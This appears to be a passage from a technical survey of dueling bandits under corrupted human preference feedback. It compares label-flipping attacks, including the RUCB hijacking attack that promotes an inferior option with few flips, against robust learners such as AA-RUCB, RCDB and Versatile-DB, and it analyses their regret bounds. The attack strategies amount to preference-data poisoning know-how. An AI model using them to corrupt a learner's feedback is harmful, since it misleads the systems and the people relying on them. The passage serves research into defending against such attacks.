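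A learner can still protect itself by continuing to try every option. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) applies this principle to ordinary bandits in a method called BARBAR, short for "Bandit Algorithm with Robustness: Bad Arms get Recourse". The method divides the run into periods that grow roughly fourfold in length. In each period, an option that seems twice as far behind the best as another gets about a quarter as many trials, but every option gets some. BARBAR estimates these gaps using only data from the previous period, so corrupted data directly affect the estimates for only one period. A good option that looks bad because of early corruption therefore keeps getting trials and can regain a larger share of them.

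With K options and total corruption C, the corruption adds at most order KC to BARBAR's regret. The guarantee suits long runs because its constants are large. With ten options, a million rounds and a 10% allowed chance of failure, BARBAR tries each option about 9,900 times in the first period alone.

Agarwal and colleagues adapted the idea to comparisons, where recovery is harder. In their model, comparing two inferior options gives no information about the best one, so if the best option is displaced as the favourite, it has to be compared with the current favourite to regain its place. Their learner allows this by keeping every option in the pool from which it draws opponents. It also replaces the favourite as soon as an opponent has won more than half of their comparisons with each other. A few flips can therefore displace the best option, but it can also return quickly.

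### Where the single pair misleads

Real learners usually compare many different pairs, and when the options share features, a label about one pair also affects the others. For any one comparison, though, a targeted flip still has 1/(2q − 1) times the average effect of an uninformed flip on the likelihood equation. The targeted flip shifts the sum in that equation by the full feature difference φ against the better option, while the uninformed flip shifts it by (2q − 1)φ on average.

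A flip moves the estimate less in directions the learner has covered well. In the earlier example, flipping one accuracy comparison moved the well-tested accuracy weight by 0.01, while flipping one brevity comparison moved the barely tested brevity weight by 0.33. If q is 0.6, an uninformed flip on a brevity comparison shifts the brevity weight by about 0.07 on average, more than six times the shift from a targeted flip on an accuracy comparison. The targeted adversary ignores this difference and flips the first C correct labels it sees, so it may use most of its budget on flips that barely change the estimate. An attacker who also chose flips by their effect on the estimate could do better, and Yang and colleagues cite earlier work that builds attacks on a fixed dataset this way.

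Shared features can also speed up recovery. After a targeted attack on one pair, the learner doesn't have to collect the 36 clean comparisons from that pair. Any comparison whose feature difference points in a similar direction helps correct the same weights, even if it includes neither of the original options.

The value of q also changes as the learner improves. Early on, the learner compares good options with bad ones, but later it mostly compares good options with each other. Their rewards are nearly equal, so q is close to one half and an uninformed flip does almost no harm on average. The greedy attack makes its flips early, while the pairs are still unequal, which gives it another advantage over a random attack that spreads the same budget over many rounds.

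Some early flips may still miss the comparisons that matter. In Agarwal and colleagues' bound, only corrupted comparisons that include the best option add to regret. A learner that drew pairs evenly from ten options would include the best one in a fifth of its comparisons, so four in five of a greedy adversary's flips would fall on other pairs. In the linear model, those flips would still do harm because they would shift the shared weights.

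The exploration bonus only partly corrects for early flips. In the algorithm of Di and colleagues, its size depends on which comparisons the learner has made and not on their labels, so a comparison with a flipped label reduces the bonus as much as one with a clean label. After 100 equally weighted comparisons in one direction, the bonus there is about a tenth of what it was after one. An attack on the opening rounds therefore leaves the learner with wrong estimates and less incentive to check them. Learners that allow for an adversary can compensate by making the bonus larger from the start or by giving uncertain comparisons less weight.

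With such protection, the differences between the attacks can almost disappear. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* reports that the average final regret of a learner with both protections varied by less than 4% across greedy, random, targeted and misleading attacks. The adversary could flip 20 of the 6,000 comparisons, and much of the regret probably came from the learner's caution, which was the same under every attack.

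## Misleading flips that promote an inferior option

The misleading adversary spends its whole flip budget on reversing the losses of one inferior option.

The misleading attack flips the same labels as the targeted attack on pairs where the promoted option is the worse one, because the promoted option loses exactly when the better option wins. On other pairs, the two attacks behave differently.

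| Pair | Targeted attack | Misleading attack |
|---|---|---|
| Promoted option and a better one | Flips wins by the better option | Flips wins by the better option |
| Promoted option and a worse one | Flips wins by the promoted option | Flips wins by the worse option, which corrects wrong labels |
| Two other options | Flips wins by the better option | Flips nothing |

Suppose the promoted option wins 30% of its clean comparisons with the best option. The adversary flips the other 70%, so a budget of 45 flips, which Di and colleagues used in their main simulation, lasts for about 64 comparisons, and the promoted option wins all of them. As after a targeted attack, the learner then needs about 160 clean comparisons before the two options have equal wins.

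With more options, the misleading adversary gains from concentrating its flips. Ten options form 45 pairs. If a learner drew the pairs evenly, a targeted adversary with 45 flips would make about one per pair, while a misleading adversary with as many flips would make about five on each of the nine pairs that include its option. The misleading adversary would need more rounds to use all its flips, since only a fifth of the rounds would include its option.

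An online learner soon stops drawing pairs evenly, though. As the promoted option wins, the learner picks it more often, which gives the adversary more labels to flip and leaves fewer rounds for unflipped comparisons between other options. An attacker who steers training on a fixed dataset towards a chosen outcome, like the one Yang and colleagues consider, doesn't gain this advantage because the comparisons are already chosen. Eventually the online learner may compare the promoted option with itself. The feature difference is then zero, so the label carries no information and the adversary has no reason to flip it.

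The adversary also has to choose which option to promote. With a budget of 45 flips, an option that wins 45% of its clean comparisons with the best option stays ahead or level for about 900 comparisons, while one that wins 30% does so for about 225. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first option's reward is only 0.20 below the best, compared with 0.85 for the second. If every one of those comparisons is against the best option, the total regret is about 180 for the first and 190 for the second. An adversary who wants exposure for a product therefore gets four times as much by promoting the close runner-up, while one who wants to damage the learner gains little from that choice.

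### Similar options rise too

When options share features, a forced win for one option also raises the estimated rewards of similar options. Di and colleagues illustrate this in a simulation with 32 options, each with five features. Every feature is either +1/√5 or −1/√5, so the options cover all combinations of signs.

Suppose the adversary reverses one loss by the promoted option against each of the other 31. Each flip shifts the likelihood equation by the difference between the two options' features, and because the features of all 32 options sum to zero, these shifts add up to a multiple of the promoted option's features. If the learner has covered all directions equally well, its estimate of θ also moves in the direction of those features. To first order, the other options then move as follows.

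| Features shared with the promoted option | Number of options | Change in estimated reward, relative to the promoted option's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | +60% |
| 3 | 10 | +20% |
| 2 | 10 | −20% |
| 1 | 5 | −60% |
| 0 | 1 | −100% |

This spillover can work against the adversary. The learner may start to show one of the five close relatives, and the adversary doesn't flip the labels on those comparisons unless the promoted option is also in the pair. When a relative loses a comparison with an unflipped label, the learner lowers the weights that the two options share, which also lowers the promoted option's estimate. A seller who promotes one product this way may also advertise a competitor's similar product.

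### How RUCB chooses a pair

An algorithm that keeps a separate record for each pair of options has no such spillover. Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues introduced one, RUCB, in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (2013). RUCB assumes that one option, called the Condorcet winner, beats every other option more than half the time, but it doesn't assume rewards or features. It still works when preferences among the remaining options form cycles.

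In round t, RUCB does the following.

1. It updates the optimistic estimate uᵢⱼ for every two options, which is i's share of wins against j plus √(α ln t / N). It sets every option's estimate against itself to one half.
2. It picks a champion from the candidate set, which holds the options whose estimates are at least one half against every rival. If the set is empty, it picks any option at random.
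3. As the champion's opponent, it picks the option with the highest optimistic estimate of beating the champion.
4. It compares the two and adds the result to their record.

Step 2 uses optimistic estimates for the champion, while step 3 uses them for its rivals. The learner can compare the champion with itself only when no rival has an optimistic estimate above one half against it. Zoghi and colleagues designed the rule this way because comparing an option with itself gives no information, so the learner should do it only once the winner is nearly certain.

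After a start-up period, RUCB provably compares any two different options at most about 4α ln t / Δ² times. An option's gap is the amount by which the winner's chance of beating it exceeds one half, and Δ is the smaller of the two options' gaps. In tests on search-ranking data, RUCB had one-fifth to one-tenth the regret of an earlier algorithm, Condorcet SAVAGE.

### Hijacking RUCB

Lyu and colleagues attack RUCB with a post-action adversary that promotes an option k. If the learner picks a pair without k, or compares k with itself, the adversary does nothing. If the learner compares k with another option, the adversary picks the winner at random, choosing k with a fixed probability p̃ that must be above one half, and flips the label if it doesn't match. With p̃ = 1, this is the misleading attack of Di and colleagues.

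The adversary doesn't need to know any true win probability, because the label that reaches the learner depends only on the coin. The learner's data look exactly like data from people who prefer k to every other option and whose other preferences are unchanged. Option k is the Condorcet winner for those people, so RUCB is working as intended when it finds k.

The flips needed depend on how soon each rival leaves the candidate set. Once i's optimistic estimate against k falls below one half, i can no longer become champion. It also can't be k's opponent, because k's estimate against itself is one half and therefore higher. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the number of comparisons needed to reach this point and keep i out until round T is at most

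(√(α ln T) + √(½ ln(1/δ)))² / (p̃ − ½)²

rounded up. For α = 0.6, T = 500,000, p̃ = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, this is 93. Nine rivals need at most 837 comparisons with k in total, so the adversary makes no more than 837 flips in half a million rounds. Since each of the K − 1 rivals needs a number of comparisons proportional to ln T, the total cost is of order K ln T.

Before it settles on k, the learner also compares the rivals with one another. With ten options there are 36 such pairs, and their number grows with K². RUCB's guarantee limits each pair to a number of comparisons proportional to ln T, so these comparisons take up at most about K² ln T rounds. The adversary flips no labels in those rounds. In all the remaining rounds, the learner compares k with itself.

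Self-comparison therefore keeps the number of flips low. If the learner always had to show two different options, it would keep comparing k with other options, and the adversary would have to keep flipping labels. With k winning 5% of clean comparisons and p̃ = 0.95, the adversary would flip about 90% of the labels in those comparisons for the rest of the run.

The paper's formula for the expected number of flips per comparison needs a small correction. The formula is (p̃ − p)/(1 − p), where p is k's true chance of winning. This is the share of k's losses that an adversary would reverse if it knew p and never reversed a win. The coin rule sometimes reverses wins as well, so for p = 0.45 and p̃ = 0.55 it makes an average of 0.505 flips per comparison, not the 0.18 that the formula gives. The K ln T result still holds, because no rule can make more than one flip per comparison.

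### The simulated attack

Lyu and colleagues tested the attack with K = 10 options, T = 500,000 rounds and α = 0.6, and promoted the weakest option. In the clean preferences, each step in rank adds 5 percentage points to the better option's chance of winning, so the best option beats the second-best 55% of the time and the weakest 95% of the time. The adversary raised the weakest option's chance of beating the best from 5% to 95%, and gave it smaller advantages over the other eight.

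RUCB makes two picks per round, and regret here counts the picks that are not the best option, so it can rise by at most two per round. Without an attack, RUCB found the best option quickly, and its regret stayed close to zero. Under attack, regret rose by almost exactly two per round, so RUCB almost never picked the best option. The number of flips grew only logarithmically, as did the number of times RUCB picked anything but the promoted option.

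Further runs varied one setting at a time, with three runs for each value:

- Raising the promoted option's win probability reduced both the flips and the picks that went to other options.
- Adding options increased the flips roughly in proportion to K, and the picks that went to other options roughly in proportion to K².
- A larger α, which makes the learner explore more, increased both.

Lowering the promoted option's win probability increases the total number of flips an attack needs, even though it reduces the number per comparison. The number of comparisons grows with 1/(p̃ − ½)², so a 55% win probability requires 81 times as many comparisons as a 95% one. An adversary that wants to save flips should therefore make its option win every time, although occasional losses might help it avoid suspicion.

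The choice of the weakest option also matters. If the adversary instead promoted the second-best of these ten options and the learner drew pairs evenly, that option would lose only 31% of its clean comparisons, and four fifths of those losses would be to worse options. Reversing the losses to worse options would only correct wrong labels. An adversary that knew the ranking could therefore avoid most of its flips by reversing only losses to the best option, although RUCB would then take longer to rule out the others.

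The simulation is important evidence because the theory doesn't cover its settings. The limit on comparisons between rivals applies only after RUCB's start-up period, which depends heavily on α. With ten options and a 5% allowed chance of failure, this period lasts 6,000 rounds for α = 1 but about 5 × 10²⁰ rounds for α = 0.6. In practice RUCB settles much sooner. Zoghi and colleagues tested it with α = 0.51, for which the guaranteed start-up period is even longer, and it performed well within 4.5 million rounds.

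### Other learners have the same weakness

The attack exploits a property of every low-regret learner, not a flaw peculiar to RUCB. Such a learner must soon concentrate on whichever option its data favour, and the adversary has changed which option that is. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Li and colleagues, 2018) had already shown this for two standard algorithms that try one option at a time and receive a numerical reward. Its adversary makes the learner choose a promoted option in almost every round, and the total change it makes to the rewards grows only with log T. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) extends the idea to every bandit algorithm whose average regret shrinks to zero, with a total change to the feedback that grows more slowly than T.

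Promoting an inferior option is harder in one way when the feedback consists of numerical rewards rather than preference labels. Jun and colleagues' adversary has to lower the rewards of competing options by more than their true advantage, which it doesn't know and must estimate from the rewards it has seen. An adversary that flips preference labels doesn't need this estimate, because it can give its option any win probability without knowing the original one.

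Lowering the rivals' rewards takes much less manipulation than raising the promoted option's reward. Jun and colleagues point out that a successful attack makes the learner choose the promoted option almost all the time, so an adversary that had to raise its reward each time would intervene in almost every round. An adversary that lowers rivals' rewards intervenes only when the learner tries a rival, which becomes rare. In a duel, a flip raises one option and lowers the other at once, but the adversary still needs few flips because it intervenes only when a rival is in the pair.

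### AA-RUCB: wider margins for a known budget

*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* calls defence against this kind of promotion an open problem. Lyu and colleagues propose one for dueling bandits, Attack-Aware RUCB (AA-RUCB), which changes a single line of the algorithm. The learner assumes that the adversary can make at most A flips and adds a third term to its optimistic estimate:

uᵢⱼ = (i's share of wins against j) + √(α ln t / N) + αA√(ln t) / (N K²)

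With A flips among N comparisons, an adversary can lower an option's share of wins by at most A/N. The extra term is meant to cover this loss, so that a good option whose record the flips have damaged stays in the candidate set and gets more comparisons. The term shrinks as honest comparisons accumulate. Lyu and colleagues prove a regret bound of order K² ln T + A√(ln T), so each extra flip in the budget adds an amount to the bound that grows only slowly with T.

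The learner has to choose A in advance. Lyu and colleagues argue that some limit is necessary, because no learner can tell chance from unlimited manipulation. Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm works without knowing the amount of corruption, but only against a pre-action adversary. AA-RUCB is identical to RUCB only if A is set to zero, so a learner that prepares for thousands of flips explores more than RUCB would, even if nobody attacks.

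In simulations with ten options and 500,000 rounds, Lyu and colleagues set the flip budget A to 10√T, or about 7,070 flips. AA-RUCB's regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds. Raising the budget from 5√T to 50√T (about 3,500 to 35,000 flips) increased regret, but its growth stayed well below linear. The same pattern held for runs of 100,000 to 1 million rounds.

### The guarantee starts too late

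The proof works only once the extra term is at least A/N. Cancelling A and N from both sides leaves the condition α√(ln t) ≥ K², or

t ≥ exp(K⁴/α²)

With K = 10 and α = 0.6, the guarantee begins after exp(27,778) rounds, a number with more than 12,000 digits. The full regret bound includes twice this number as a constant, which the order notation omits because it doesn't depend on T. For any feasible run, the bound is therefore far larger than the worst possible regret.

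Other settings don't help much. With ten options, α would have to be about 28 for the guarantee to begin by round 500,000, and the learner would then explore nearly fifty times as much as with α = 0.6. Even with two options and α = 1, the guarantee begins only after about 9 million rounds, although RUCB's own start-up period becomes short at α = 1.

RUCB works well long before its own guarantee applies, so a late guarantee doesn't prove that the defence fails. But the extra term is small enough to raise doubt. At the end of the 500,000 simulated rounds, α√(ln t)/K² is only about 0.022, so a learner configured for 7,070 flips has a margin that covers about 154 on any one pair.

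That margin still makes the attack harder. With p̃ = 0.95 and the same 1% allowance for failure, driving one rival out of the candidate set until the end of the run takes about 570 comparisons with the promoted option, up from 93. Driving out nine rivals takes about 5,100. The adversary could flip every label in those comparisons and stay within its budget of 7,070, and the learner would then compare the promoted option with itself for the rest of the run. The reported simulations may look better because their adversary gave its option only small advantages over some rivals, which uses up flips much faster. A test in which the promoted option wins 95% or all of its comparisons with every rival would show whether this explains the better results.

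Adding the full A/N to each estimate would cover the worst case from the first round, but it would greatly slow learning. The best option in the simulation has an advantage of only 0.05 over its closest rival, and the learner would need more than 140,000 comparisons of that pair before A/N fell below 0.05. For all nine rivals, the total would be about 400,000 comparisons, or four fifths of the run. Lyu and colleagues avoid this slowdown by dividing the term by K². The division also removes the factor K² from the part of the regret bound that depends on A, but it delays the guarantee. Weighted estimation also widens the learner's margins, but it first limits how far any single label can move the estimate.

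## Limiting the damage by weighting comparisons

Robust Contextual Dueling Bandits (RCDB), the learner that Di and colleagues propose, limits how far any single label can move its estimate by giving less weight to kinds of comparison it has rarely made. It does this without identifying which labels an adversary has flipped.

### How RCDB works

RCDB uses the linear reward model, in which φᵢ is the feature difference of the i-th pair and oᵢ is the observed label. Round t goes as follows.

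1. The learner summarises its past comparisons in a weighted covariance matrix, Vₜ = λI + κ Σᵢ wᵢφᵢφᵢᵀ. Here wᵢ is the weight of comparison i, and κ is the smallest slope that the link function can have for any pair the learner might meet.
2. It estimates θ by solving the weighted likelihood equation, λθ + Σᵢ wᵢ(σ(⟨φᵢ, θ⟩) − oᵢ)φᵢ = 0.
3. It sees the context and picks the pair (a, b) with the highest value of ⟨θₜ, φ(xₜ,a) + φ(xₜ,b)⟩ + β‖φ(xₜ,a) − φ(xₜ,b)‖.
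4. It receives the label and gives the comparison the weight wₜ = min(1, α/‖φₜ‖).

The norm in steps 3 and 4 is ‖φ‖ = √(φᵀVₜ⁻¹φ), where Vₜ is the covariance matrix. It measures how uncertain the learner is about a pair. It is large when few past comparisons have pointed in the direction of φ, and it shrinks as more of them do.

The score in step 3 is the sum of the two estimated rewards plus the exploration bonus. Suppose the learner's two best answers have estimated rewards of 2.5 and 2.4. Showing the first answer on both sides scores 5.0 with no bonus, because an answer does not differ from itself. Showing both answers scores 4.9 plus the bonus, so the learner compares them only while the bonus is above 0.1. With k answers, the learner has to check on the order of k² pairs in each round.

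In step 4, the learner gives full weight to any comparison whose uncertainty is at most α and scales the others down. Di and colleagues motivate this rule with an approximate calculation showing that a new label adds variance of at most ‖φₜ‖² to the predicted win probability. Dividing by ‖φₜ‖ offsets that variance. Their proof does not rely on the approximation.

Suppose the covariance matrix has the values from the earlier example, 101 for accuracy and 3 for brevity, and α is 0.1. A pair that differs only in accuracy has an uncertainty of 1/√101, or just under 0.1, so its label counts in full. A pair that differs only in brevity has an uncertainty of 1/√3, or 0.58, so its label gets a weight of 0.17. Flipping the brevity label now moves the brevity entry of θ by about 0.06 instead of 0.33. That is about six times as far as an accuracy flip moves the accuracy entry, compared with over thirty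 times without weights.

The learner sets the weight without using the new label, so an honest label and a flipped one for the same pair get the same weight. The learner also gives less weight to honest labels on unfamiliar comparisons, such as those involving a new style of chatbot answer, until it has more comparisons like them.

### Why each flip adds at most α

Di and colleagues measure the error in θₜ on a scale set by Vₜ, so that an error counts for more in directions the learner has covered well. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the error in every round is no larger than

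β = √λ·B + αC + √(d log((1 + 2T/λ)/δ) / κ)

where B is an upper limit on the length of θ. This β, called the confidence radius, is also the multiplier of the exploration bonus. Its first term comes from the constant λ that keeps the estimate moderate, and its last term comes from the randomness of honest answers.

The middle term comes from the flipped labels. Each one shifts the weighted likelihood equation by wᵢφᵢ. Measured with the inverse covariance matrix, this shift has size wᵢ‖φᵢ‖, which the weight rule keeps at or below α. Later comparisons can only enlarge the covariance matrix, which shrinks the shift. The C flips therefore add at most αC to the error, even if they all push the estimate in the same direction.

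The learner then sets α = √d/(C√κ), which makes the middle term √(d/κ) for any C. The last term is at least that large in any realistic run. A learner that prepares for 1,000 flips therefore has the same confidence radius as one that prepares for 10.

The weighting also slows learning. If all feature differences have length 1, the learner needs up to about 2C²/d comparisons in a direction before it gives new comparisons there full weight. For C = 45 and five features, that is about 800 comparisons. Over all d directions, the total is up to about 2C², enough to fill a whole run once C is close to √T.

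### What an unweighted learner loses

Without weights, a flip in a direction that the learner has never explored can add as much as 1/√λ to the error, if feature differences have a length of at most 1. The simplest way to allow for C flips is to add C/√λ to the confidence radius. But the radius multiplies the exploration bonus in every round, so the regret bound has a term of order C√(dT).

A more careful count gives a smaller bound, because the learner can't make many comparisons in poorly covered directions before those comparisons improve the coverage. The unweighted radius then grows only with √(Cd/κ), and the regret bound becomes of order d√(CT)/κ. With 10,000 rounds and 100 flips, and ignoring d, κ and the constants, the simple allowance gives a bound of 10,000, which is no better than choosing badly in every round. The careful count gives 1,000, and weighting gives √T + C = 200.

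These figures compare guarantees, and an unweighted learner may do better in practice than its guarantee. The 20-flip simulation in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* also included unweighted learners. When the learner already knew how its environment responded to its choices, the weighted learner's average final regret was between 2,603 and 2,700 across the four attacks. An unweighted learner that added C/√λ to its radius averaged between 5,367 and 5,505, and it had higher regret than the weighted learner in all ten paired trials under every attack.

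A third learner used no weights and ignored the possibility of flips. In a run of that length, it could have lower regret than the protected learners because it explored less. Protection can therefore add more regret than the attack does when the run is short and there are few flips. However, the unprotected learner's confidence region became unreliable as the number of flips grew. The region contained the true θ throughout the run in eight of ten trials with 60 flips, and in none with 80.

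### The regret bound

The confidence radius β limits the regret in a single round. If the error in θₜ is at most β, the learner's estimate of the reward gap in any pair is wrong by at most β‖φ‖. Because the learner picks the pair with the highest score, including the bonus, its regret in round t is at most 2β‖φₜ‖. The regret can therefore be large only in rounds where the learner is uncertain, and the comparison it makes in such a round reduces that uncertainty.

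Adding up the rounds, Di and colleagues prove that with high probability

Regret(T) = Õ(d√T/κ + dC/κ)

Here d is the number of features, T is the number of rounds, C is the flip budget, and κ is the smallest slope of the link function. Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors.

The first term bounds the regret from learning from honest but noisy answers, and the second bounds the regret added by the flips. Because the terms add, flips don't change the order of the bound until C exceeds √T, which is 1,000 flips in a million rounds. For fixed d and κ, average regret still shrinks towards zero as long as C grows more slowly than T.

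The proof doesn't depend on how the adversary chooses which labels to flip. The adversary may see the pair and the clean label, know θ and the learner's algorithm, and save its flips for the comparisons with the most influence. The guarantee therefore covers the greedy, random, targeted and misleading attacks, and every other way of using C flips. It can't show which attack is worst, because it counts every flip at the full α, even a greedy flip that happens to correct a wrong label.

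The guarantee gives less protection against a misleading adversary that promotes a close runner-up, because such an attack can succeed while causing little regret.

The constants are also large. With five features, 45 flips, the logistic link, B = 1 and a 5% chance of failure, regret can be at most 4 per round, and the explicit bound in the proof falls below that maximum only after about 1.3 million rounds. Even with no flips (C = 0), this takes about 580,000 rounds. For shorter runs, the evidence for RCDB has to come from simulations.

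### Why no learner can do much better

Di and colleagues also prove that no learner can improve on the order of this bound for every link function. To handle the flips, they adapt an argument Bogunovic and colleagues made for numerical rewards.

Suppose one of d options has a reward of ¼ and the rest have a reward of 0. With the link function the proof uses, the best option wins ¾ of its comparisons, and every other comparison is a coin toss. The adversary knows which option is best and replaces the label with a coin toss whenever that option is in the pair, stopping after C such comparisons. Until then, every label is a coin toss, so the learner can't tell which option is best.

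Each round includes two options, so at most d/2 options can appear C times in dC/4 rounds. With 10 options and C = 100, for example, 250 rounds have 500 places, and at most five options can fill 100 of them each. At least half the options have therefore not appeared often enough to exhaust the adversary's budget. If the best option is one of those, the learner has learned nothing about it and has lost up to ½ in every round without it, for a total loss of order dC.

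The adversary in this proof wastes effort, because a coin toss changes the label only half the time. It could produce the same even record with half as many flips by flipping a third of the best option's wins instead. That would change the constant in the lower bound but not its order.

A separate argument shows that regret of order d√T is unavoidable even with honest labels. To bring in κ, Di and colleagues flatten the link function by a factor of κ and multiply the rewards by 1/κ. The learner sees the same labels, but each mistake adds 1/κ times as much regret. The lower bound is therefore of order (d√T + dC)/κ, provided T is at least as large as both dC and 4d²/25.

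### RCDB-S for the logistic link

The lower bound uses a link function whose slope is κ even for two equally good options. The logistic function has a slope that small only for pairs with the largest reward gaps. Under Di and colleagues' assumptions, rewards can differ by up to 2B, so 1/κ is about 57 for B = 2 and about 3,000 for B = 4. RCDB incurs this factor in every round, although a learner that has found the good options mostly compares pairs for which the slope is close to ¼.

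RCDB-S, a second algorithm in the same paper, estimates the slope separately for each comparison. It takes the estimated reward gap, adds a margin for error and uses the slope at that larger gap, or κ if κ is greater. These slopes replace κ in the covariance matrix that determines the exploration bonus. The regret bound becomes

Õ(dB^1.5·√T + dBC/κ + d²B²(1/κ² + B/κ))

For B = 2, the factor in front of d√T falls from 57 to 2.8. The last term is a fixed amount added for the early rounds, when the learner still makes lopsided comparisons. It is so large that, with five features and no flips, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the RCDB-S bound becomes the lower of the two only after about 1.5 million rounds.

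The damage from the flips still contains a factor of 1/κ. Di and colleagues explain that an adversary who sees the pair can save its flips for lopsided comparisons, where the slope is close to κ.

### When nobody knows the budget

RCDB needs C to set α, but a learner rarely knows how many labels an adversary can flip. Di and colleagues replace C with a tolerance threshold C̄ that the learner chooses in advance. If the adversary makes no more than C̄ flips, regret is at most of order (d√T + dC̄)/κ. If it makes more, the theorem guarantees only that regret is at most proportional to T, which is true of any learner.

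A threshold of √T is a natural choice because it leaves the order of the bound unchanged when nobody attacks. In a run of a million rounds, it covers 1,000 flips. Raising the threshold to about 31,600 covers that many flips but makes the bound about 16 times as large, even if no labels are flipped.

Some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable. Di and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by He and colleagues that no learner can have nearly optimal regret on clean data and also keep its regret sublinear when corruption reaches the order of √T.

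Suppose A is better than B by 1, and with honest labels the learner's regret stays below 1,000 in a million rounds. The learner can then show B fewer than 1,000 times. Now suppose B is better than A by 1. A post-action adversary waits until the learner compares B with A, then flips labels so that B appears to lose as often as it did before. The learner receives the same kind of data as in the first case, so it again shows B fewer than 1,000 times. The adversary has therefore caused a regret of almost 2 million with fewer than 1,000 flips. The learner could detect the deception only by trying B more often, which would raise its regret in the first case.

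A pre-action adversary can't do this with only a few alterations if the learner tries B at random times. To make B always appear to lose, it would have to alter the outcome in every round where that might be necessary, or about 460,000 times in a million rounds. The randomness lets a learner adapt to a budget it doesn't know. COBE, the technique mentioned earlier for doing this, works only against pre-action adversaries.

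### Robust learners for a fixed list of options

Two earlier algorithms handle an unknown amount of corruption when there are K options and no features. Both assume a pre-action adversary and a Condorcet winner, and both measure regret in win probabilities. Δᵢ is again option i's gap to the winner.

Agarwal and colleagues call theirs Winner Isolation With Recourse (WIWR). It is the learner described earlier that keeps a favourite and draws an opponent at random. Like BARBAR, it bases its draws on the gaps it estimated in the previous period. Comparisons against a false favourite also distort these estimates. The proof treats them as extra corruption and shows that the number of such rounds is limited. The regret bound is of order

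K²C/Δmin + Σᵢ (K²/Δᵢ²) log(K/Δᵢ) + Σᵢ (log T)/Δᵢ

up to smaller factors, where Δmin is the smallest gap and C counts only reversed outcomes that involve the winner.

Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, found a simpler method with a much better bound. Their learner, Versatile-DB, runs two copies of an algorithm for ordinary bandits. One copy picks the first option, the other picks the second, and each treats winning the comparison as its reward. From the point of view of either copy, the rewards keep changing because its opponent keeps learning. Saha and Gaillard therefore use an ordinary bandit algorithm that works well both when rewards follow fixed probabilities and when an adversary chooses them. With corruption C, the expected regret is at most

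Σᵢ (4 log T + 12)/Δᵢ + 4 log T + 1/Δmin + 1.5√K + 8 + 2C

Each reversed outcome adds at most 2 to Versatile-DB's bound, however many options there are and however close they are. In the simulated attack on RUCB, the best of the ten options has gaps of 0.05 to 0.45 over the others. With those gaps, each reversed outcome adds about 100/0.05 = 2,000 to WIWR's bound, before constants, so about 500 of them would make the bound useless for a million rounds. Versatile-DB's bound for the same run is about 3,900 plus 2C, out of a possible 450,000. WIWR is also slow to start. With a 10% allowance for failure, its first period lasts about 1.2 million rounds, during which it draws opponents evenly from all ten options.

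| Learner | Cost of corruption in the regret bound | Adversary | Needs to know C |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIWR | K²C/Δmin | Pre-action | No |
| Versatile-DB | 2C | Pre-action | No |
| RCDB | dC/κ | Post-action | Yes |

RCDB looks more vulnerable to flipped labels than Versatile-DB because its adversary does more damage with each flip. In the lower-bound example, a post-action adversary alters one label when the best option appears, whereas a pre-action adversary would have to alter all d − 1 of that option's comparisons in every round.

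Versatile-DB's guarantee also doesn't carry over to a post-action adversary. The algorithm divides each outcome by the probability of the option it drew, the correction that Di and Gu show is vulnerable to such an adversary.

Saha and Gaillard tested Versatile-DB with ten options while flipping 20% or 40% of the labels at random throughout the run. It had the lowest regret of the five algorithms they compared, which included RUCB but not WIWR. The test was mild in one respect, because random flips at a rate below one half don't change which option in a pair is more likely to win.

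### Corruption that fades over time

Feedback can be wrong even without an attacker. People who are new to a kind of product may misjudge what they like and improve with experience. Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, asked whether learning becomes easier if the errors are certain to fade.

In their model, corruption changes the reward difference that the person perceives, and the person then answers as usual. The change in round t is at most a constant times t^(ρ−1), where ρ is between 0 and 1, so the total over T rounds grows no faster than T^ρ. With ρ = 0.75 and a constant of 1, the corruption in round 10,000 is at most 0.1. Under the logistic link, that can raise a 50% chance of winning only to about 52.5%, whereas a flip reverses the answer.

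The learner gains very little from the errors fading over time. Cheng and colleagues prove that any learner can face regret of order d·max(√T, T^ρ), even if it is given ρ. For ρ = 0.75 and 10,000 rounds, T^ρ is 1,000 and √T is 100, so these weak, shrinking errors can multiply regret by about ten. The bound has the same order as the one for an adversary that can use a budget of T^ρ at any time.

Cheng and colleagues present this as a hint that fading errors are no easier to handle than arbitrary ones. They don't draw a firm conclusion because their options form a continuous range and the reward is a curved function with a single peak, unlike the linear rewards of Di and colleagues. For the same reason, they don't use weighted estimation. Their algorithm, RoSMID, moves its current choice step by step in the direction that comparisons suggest will increase the reward. It matches the lower bound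 up to logarithmic factors, but it requires ρ as an input.

### Delayed labels, rare bad outcomes and changing rewards

Three papers from 2026 extend these methods to harder settings, and the first two use the weights of Di and colleagues directly.

Oh also allows for delays, so a label may arrive many rounds after its comparison. A missing label affects the estimate in much the same way as a false one, and the same weights can limit the effect of both. Oh sets α to √d/(C + D), where D is the average delay if delays are random, or the square root of the total delay if an adversary chooses them. The regret bound is of order d(√T + C + D).

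For C and D to add in the bound rather than multiply, the learner must calculate its uncertainty from every pair it has shown, including pairs whose labels haven't arrived. It can do this because it knows a pair's features as soon as it shows the pair. In simulations with C = 25 and D = 100, Oh's algorithm consistently had lower regret than RCDB, which doesn't account for delays. Oh also allows some features to become visible only after the choice, such as how long a food delivery took. The learner has to predict these features, which adds another term to the bound.

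*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* applies the weights to a learner that cares about its worst results. Instead of average reward, the learner maximises the average over the worst fraction s of outcomes. With T comparisons, the regret bound is of order

(d/κ)√(T/s) + dC/(κs)

When s = 0.2, the loss from learning grows by a factor of about 2.2, but the loss from the flips grows by a factor of 5. The loss from the flips grows more because the objective can magnify an error about a bad outcome by up to 1/s, and an adversary can concentrate its flips on those outcomes.

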